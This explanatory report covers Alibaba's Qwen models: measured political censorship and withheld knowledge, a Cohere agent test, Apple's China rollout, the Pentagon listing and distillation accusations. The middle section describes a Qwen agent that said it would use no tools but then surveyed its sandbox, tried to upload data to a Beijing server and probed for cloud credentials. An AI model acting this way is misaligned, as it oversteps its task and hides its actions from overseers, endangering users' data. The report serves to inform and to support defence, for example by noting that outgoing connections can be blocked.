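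Much of this disagreement comes from what the testers counted. Liu and colleagues found that in English, the four Chinese models' refusal rate was about 62 percentage points higher for requests about China than for requests about other countries. In Chinese, the gap was only 18 points, partly because the models more often gave evasive or partial answers instead of refusing. Such answers made up about 23% of their responses to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Counting them as failures widened the Chinese-language gap to 32 points.

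CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, measures the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. In November 2025 it compared several models, including Qwen3-Next-80B, in four languages. The main subject was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, whose answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

Training data probably explains part of the language effect. The Chinese text that models learn from includes state media, and Liu and colleagues cite a study in *Nature* which found that this material can make a model's answers more favourable to Chinese institutions and leaders. Fortune (2026) reported that the effect may extend to American models, though without evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated them. A model may therefore pick up some official framing without its developer deciding to include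 it.

### Do modified models keep the censorship?

Developers have made more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, and no single finding applies to all of them. A copy that has only been compressed should behave much like the original. Further training, even on material unrelated to China, can weaken the censorship but does not reliably remove it. Rager and colleagues, cited by Casademunt and colleagues, found refusals in line with Party positions even in models labelled "decensored".

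How much censorship a model inherits also seems to depend on which model the developer starts from. DeepSeek made one of its models by training Meta's Llama on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Casademunt and colleagues found that this model gave false answers much less often than R1. A model built from Qwen's weights may inherit more censorship than a different model trained only on Qwen's answers, although one example is weak evidence.

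There is good evidence that Qwen models withhold facts they have learned. Casademunt and colleagues noticed that Qwen3 sometimes correctly answered a question that it usually answered falsely. They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B further on data that contained nothing about the censored topics. Over ten attempts at each question, the share of relevant facts it gave correctly rose from 26% to 73%. The new training could not have taught it those facts, so it must have learned them earlier.

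The models could also judge whether their own answers were false almost as accurately as an uncensored model. But no technique in the study eliminated all the false answers.

### The attempted upload to Beijing

Outside evidence on security is harder to tie to individual Qwen models. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, published safety and security ratings for 15 models, nine of them from Qwen, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT did not say which model most of the results belonged to, but it put only four of the 15 in its two lowest risk groups, so it must have rated at least five Qwen models medium risk or worse.

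On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. Cohere had connected Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to software tools and given it a Microsoft test for AI agents that do a security analyst's work. The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads. According to the paper, the model's written reasoning included a statement that it would use no tools.

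*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Cohere test in which the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. The model then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked. The test environment had no internet connection, so nothing got out. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule.

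Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million agent actions a week could have up to 100 such attempts.

Cohere also looked for a trigger by giving the model the beginning of its own command and sampling hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to contact an address where cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere reads this as an attempt to take credentials, though the test environment held none. These percentages are much higher than one in 100,000 because the model was given the start of a suspicious command, so they do not describe normal use.

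Cohere could not tell whether the upload attempt was deliberate or left over from training, for example from Alibaba's training environments. A leftover seems more likely because the model tried to send a test string instead of a user's data, and the re-run was normal. If Alibaba trained its agents on its own cloud, their training would have included many commands involving its storage servers. But someone hiding a deliberate function would also make it rare, so the test cannot rule that out.

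Cohere has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells its own models to businesses and governments as "sovereign AI", and AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes that it competes with open-weight models such as Qwen. This is a reason for another laboratory to repeat the test, but it does not make the recorded commands false. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". The upload test involved only one model, so it cannot support that claim about the whole family. Alibaba was not immediately available for comment when AsiaOne reported the story.

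The test shows that, contrary to a common belief, data can leave a company that runs an open model on its own servers. The weights cannot send anything by themselves, but an agent can upload data if the software around the model carries out its commands and the machine has a network connection. Blocking outgoing connections, as Cohere did, prevents such an upload whatever its cause. Monitoring only the model's written reasoning would have missed this one.

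Three weeks later, Alibaba announced new safety measures with Qwen4-Max. Stan reports that the company removed training data that would make the model better at cyberattacks but kept data for defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws. It also added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These measures mainly address misuse by people, but nobody had asked for the upload in Cohere's test.

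## How did Qwen come to Apple's devices in China, and how has the US responded to Alibaba's AI?

Apple turned to Qwen in China because OpenAI's ChatGPT, which answers some requests on Apple devices elsewhere, is not available there. Developers in China began testing Apple's AI features with Qwen in November 2026, and Apple plans a public release in December. In the US, the Pentagon has put Alibaba on a list of companies with alleged military ties, and Anthropic has accused Alibaba of copying from Claude. The list keeps Alibaba out of Pentagon contracts but does not stop American companies from downloading and using Qwen.

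### Why Apple needed a Chinese partner

Apple Intelligence is the set of AI features built into Apple's phones, tablets, computers and headset. Apple's own models do routine work such as summarising emails, and outside China users can pass harder questions to ChatGPT. OpenAI can't operate in China, as 9to5Mac explained, so Apple had to find a domestic company for that role. Apple also had to register its service with China's internet regulator before offering it to the public.

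Techlicious describes the rule more strictly, saying that AI services in China must run on models and infrastructure from locally licensed companies. This probably overstates the rule, because Apple later obtained a Chinese filing number for its own model.

Apple considered Baidu, DeepSeek and Tencent before choosing Alibaba. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, confirmed the partnership at a conference in Dubai on 13 February 2025. "They want to use our AI to power their phones," Tsai said, according to CGTN's *Alibaba confirms partnership with Apple on AI features* (2025).

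### From the announcement to the developer test

By May 2025 the White House and members of the House Select Committee on China were questioning Apple about the deal. DealStreetAsia's *Trump administration concerned by Apple's plan to put Alibaba's AI on iPhones* summarises their worries, which The New York Times first reported. Officials feared that the deal would help a Chinese company improve its AI, spread chatbots with censorship limits, and expose Apple further to Chinese laws on censorship and data sharing. They asked Apple's executives what data Alibaba would receive and what Apple had promised Chinese regulators. The executives could not answer most of these questions, according to The American Bazaar.

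The deal survived, but Chinese approval took more than another year. On 30 March 2026 the service briefly appeared on some iPhones in mainland China. Apple called this a software glitch and said the launch still depended on regulators, City News Service reported.

On 15 July China's internet regulator announced the registration of seven AI services that run on phones, including those of Apple, Huawei and OPPO (TechNode (2026)). Alibaba confirmed that Qwen would be part of Apple's service. Apple then needed a second clearance, from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which licenses phones for use on Chinese networks. In October the ministry published records that allowed Apple to add two Alibaba models, Qwen and the image generator Tongyi Wanxiang, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026).

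Tim Cook, now Apple's executive chairman, said in Shanghai on 15 October that China had approved Apple Intelligence. He expected a test version that month, but it arrived on 4 November.

The models in the October records have filing numbers that appear to contain older dates, although China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) calls the models newly filed. Qwen's number ends in 20230901, which fits its public launch in September 2023. Apple's contains 20250616, and if that is also a date, Apple filed its own model 13 months before the regulator announced the registration of its service. The new step in October was probably adding these models to the phones' licences.

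MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reported on 2 December that the service was due to reach ordinary users later that month, with the iOS 27.3 update.

### What Apple's models, Qwen and Baidu do

Early reports differ on how much of the service depends on Qwen. Techlicious wrote that Qwen would power the service's text and image features. China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) reports that Apple's announcement at the end of October gives Qwen a narrower role, similar to ChatGPT's outside China. Users choose whether to turn Qwen on, and they must give permission before the phone sends it a question, document or image.

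| Provider | Role in the Chinese version |
|---|---|
| Apple | Probably live translation, removing objects from photos, summaries, suggested replies, rewriting and proofreading |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Broader answers in Siri, questions about photos and documents, new text and images through "Compose with Qwen", and identifying objects and places through "Ask Qwen" |
| Baidu | Unclear |

The Apple row is partly an inference. The announcement lists these features separately from Qwen's, and Apple has a registered model that could run them.

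Baidu's role is harder to establish. In July, 9to5Mac quoted a Reuters report in which an unnamed source said Apple would use models from both Baidu and Alibaba. Techlicious wrote that Baidu had confirmed working with Apple, and ChinaTechNews still named both companies in October. However, the three filing numbers China Daily lists from the ministry's records belong to Apple and Alibaba, and its account of Apple's announcement mentions only Qwen. Baidu may supply something other than a language model, or its contribution may come later.

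Code in a test version of iOS 27 refers to a "security mechanism" that phones would automatically download and update from an unnamed Chinese company, according to TechNode. The mechanism is probably a content filter, given China's rules for public AI services. The code also indicates that phones would process requests on the device, without sending them to Apple or the Chinese company.

That cannot apply to the requests that users agree to send to Qwen. Alibaba has promised not to train its models on these requests, which partly addresses the American worry that the deal would improve its AI. But outsiders cannot easily check the promise, and it leaves open what data Chinese authorities could demand. The worry about spreading censored chatbots is weaker, because this version of the service is for China, where Alibaba already offers Qwen under the same rules.

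The first release leaves out the more advanced Siri that Apple presented in June 2026. It will work on the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max, the iPhone 16 and later models, with the device and Siri set to English or Simplified Chinese.

### Alleged help to China's military

The most serious American allegation is about Alibaba as a company rather than Qwen. On 15 November 2025, the Financial Times reported that a White House memo claimed Alibaba gave technical support to Chinese military operations against US targets. According to AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025), the memo also claimed that Alibaba gave customers' IP addresses, Wi-Fi information and payment records to Chinese authorities and the People's Liberation Army.

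The Financial Times could not verify these claims, and the memo did not give details of the targets, according to Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025). Alibaba called the claims "completely false" and blamed a "rogue voice" trying to undermine President Trump's trade deal with China. The Chinese embassy said that Beijing would never require companies to provide data located abroad in violation of local laws. US officials may have unreleased intelligence, but they made public almost nothing that outsiders can test.

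In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, argued that Alibaba has "no choice" but to hand over sensitive data. His argument is about the Chinese state's power over its companies, so it gives a reason to worry about any large Chinese cloud provider, but it is not evidence that Alibaba did what the memo describes.

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, along with Baidu and the carmaker BYD. *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD* (Tang, 2026) reported that the list had grown from about 130 entities to 188. Congress requires the Pentagon to name companies that China's military controls or that contribute to China's defence industry, so a company can be listed without making weapons or taking orders from the military.

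The Pentagon's stated grounds differ from the memo's claims. It says Alibaba contributes to the defence industry through its affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and is also affiliated with the commission that supervises China's state-owned companies. Alibaba sued later that month in San Jose, California. *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) quotes the company's reply about the ministry: "A regulator is not an affiliate." Alibaba also said it has an independent board, no military licence and no relationship with the commission.

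Alibaba has a point about the ministry, which also licenses iPhones for Chinese networks. If regulation alone counted as affiliation, Apple and many other foreign companies in China would qualify. But the Pentagon may have evidence of closer ties, and courts often defer to the government on national security. The Chinese drone maker DJI also sued to get off the list. A judge ruled against it in 2025, and it has appealed.

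On 26 October 2026 Alibaba won a preliminary injunction against a related rule that barred the Pentagon from doing business with any company that lobbies for Alibaba. Large Washington lobbying firms had rushed to drop Alibaba and other Chinese clients after the rule took effect. The court will decide separately whether Alibaba stays on the list, according to Morningstar's *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026).

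A CBS report implied that the injunction had suspended the listing. McCarthy (2026) corrected this on 27 November in *Alibaba's U.S. Blacklisting Remains in Effect*. McCarthy, a conservative legal commentator, also thinks Alibaba's suit is nearly certain to fail, because the US constitution leaves such judgements mainly to the president and Congress. The DJI ruling supports that forecast, but "nearly certain" seems too confident while DJI's appeal is pending.

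### Alleged copying of Claude

Anthropic accuses Alibaba of distillation without permission, which means training its own models on Claude's answers. In a June 2026 letter, Anthropic claimed that about 25,000 fake accounts had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. In September it put the number of exchanges at 151 million. The increase may reflect new activity, a longer period or accounts that Anthropic had not previously linked to Alibaba.

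On 8 September, US security agencies named Alibaba among six firms in an advisory. The advisory strengthens the accusation if the agencies had their own evidence, but it isn't independent confirmation if they relied mainly on what AI companies told them.

Account records can be good evidence that one operator runs many accounts. A company like Anthropic can see how customers pay, which network addresses they use, when they are active and what they ask. Thousands of accounts that share payment details and send nearly identical prompts are unlikely to belong to separate people. Network addresses or payments may link the operator to a particular company. The prompts can also suggest a purpose. Someone who requests worked solutions to thousands of unrelated mathematics problems is more likely to be collecting training data than doing ordinary work.

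The records end with the answers Claude sent and do not show which ones Alibaba kept, whether it trained on them, or which Qwen model they went into. Some exchanges could have been used to compare Claude with Qwen or to help programmers with their work. Staff at Chinese technology companies do use Claude this way. On the day it published *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026), TechNode also reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was tightening its employees' access to Claude, even for those who paid for it themselves.

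The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of their value. If each answer had, for illustration, 1,000 tokens, 29 million exchanges would yield 29 billion tokens. That is less than 0.1% of the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's training data, and 151 million would yield about 0.4%. But the later stages of training need far less data. One of Qwen3's reinforcement learning stages used only 3,995 problems. At such a stage, a small set of excellent answers could matter more than billions of ordinary web pages.

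Only Alibaba could measure the gain, by training the same Qwen model twice, with and without Claude's answers, and comparing the results. Qwen's benchmark scores cannot isolate the effect of those answers, because Alibaba also changed the architecture, data and training methods over the same period.

Distillation is an ordinary method when a developer uses its own models or has permission. Alibaba restricted it in its first Qwen licence, claiming the same kind of protection that Anthropic now wants for Claude.

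### A Chinese model on a US government website

The third American concern is dependence on Chinese models. In September 2026, the website of the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules and public notices, removed a search tool that used Qwen.

Experts saw little security risk in the Federal Register tool, with good reason. Everything in the Federal Register is public, so the tool had no secret documents to leak. A model that only helps match questions with documents also cannot upload files, unlike the agent in Cohere's test, which could run commands. Users' questions could be more sensitive, but Alibaba doesn't receive them if the model runs on American servers.

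The remaining risk is that a model's political training could affect which documents it shows. This matters less for a search tool than for a chatbot, because readers can open the original documents and search for them in other ways. The political case for removal was probably stronger than the technical one, because Alibaba was already on the Pentagon's list.

### American companies that use Qwen, and their alternatives

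Several major US technology companies have used Qwen, according to Trivium China (2025), a research firm that follows Chinese policy. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer service agent and called the model good, fast and cheap. Airbnb also used models from other developers, including OpenAI. NVIDIA has published a guide to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which suggests that it expects customers to run the model on its chips.

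An American company that downloads Qwen depends less on Alibaba than one that uses Alibaba's cloud. Alibaba cannot switch off the downloaded copy, and the Apache 2.0 license lets the company keep using and modifying it. But the company still depends on Alibaba for better versions, which Alibaba can keep closed, as it has with Qwen4-Max, or release on stricter terms, as it did with Qwen3.8-Max.

Trivium China described a worry in Washington that no American alternatives had equally permissive licences. That was already an overstatement in November 2025, because OpenAI had released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0 that August and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models had the same licence. American models were also competitive in some sizes, as gpt-oss-120b showed when it later passed Qwen3-235B-A22B in downloads.

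Amazon added another option, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. It is an open-weight model that Amazon presents as an American alternative to Chinese ones. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests. An American company that wants a large open model can therefore avoid Chinese ones, though perhaps at lower quality. Qwen's small models may be harder to replace, because developers have built so much on them.

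### Which US restrictions are in force

The main legal restriction on Alibaba comes from its place on the Pentagon's list. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has been unable to sign contracts directly with Alibaba since 30 June 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026) reports that from 2027 the restrictions should also cover listed companies' products and services that the Pentagon buys through other suppliers. The listing imposes no direct sanctions, and Alibaba can still do business in the US.

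The listing does Alibaba little immediate harm. Chelsey Tam, an analyst at Morningstar, said that Alibaba has a negligible presence in the US, but that the listing could still deter American investors and business partners.

In the defence act for the 2026 budget year, Congress also ordered the Pentagon to keep AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, off its systems. A broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would stop federal agencies from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with some exceptions. After the June listing, the House Select Committee went further in nonbinding statements, saying that no American company should do business with the firms on the list and that US exchanges should delist those whose shares they trade.

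No measure in force bans private American companies from using Qwen. Defence contractors face more uncertainty. A contractor might build a free Qwen model into software it sells to the Pentagon without buying anything from Alibaba. How much the 2027 rules affect the use of Qwen could depend on whether they treat that model as an Alibaba product.
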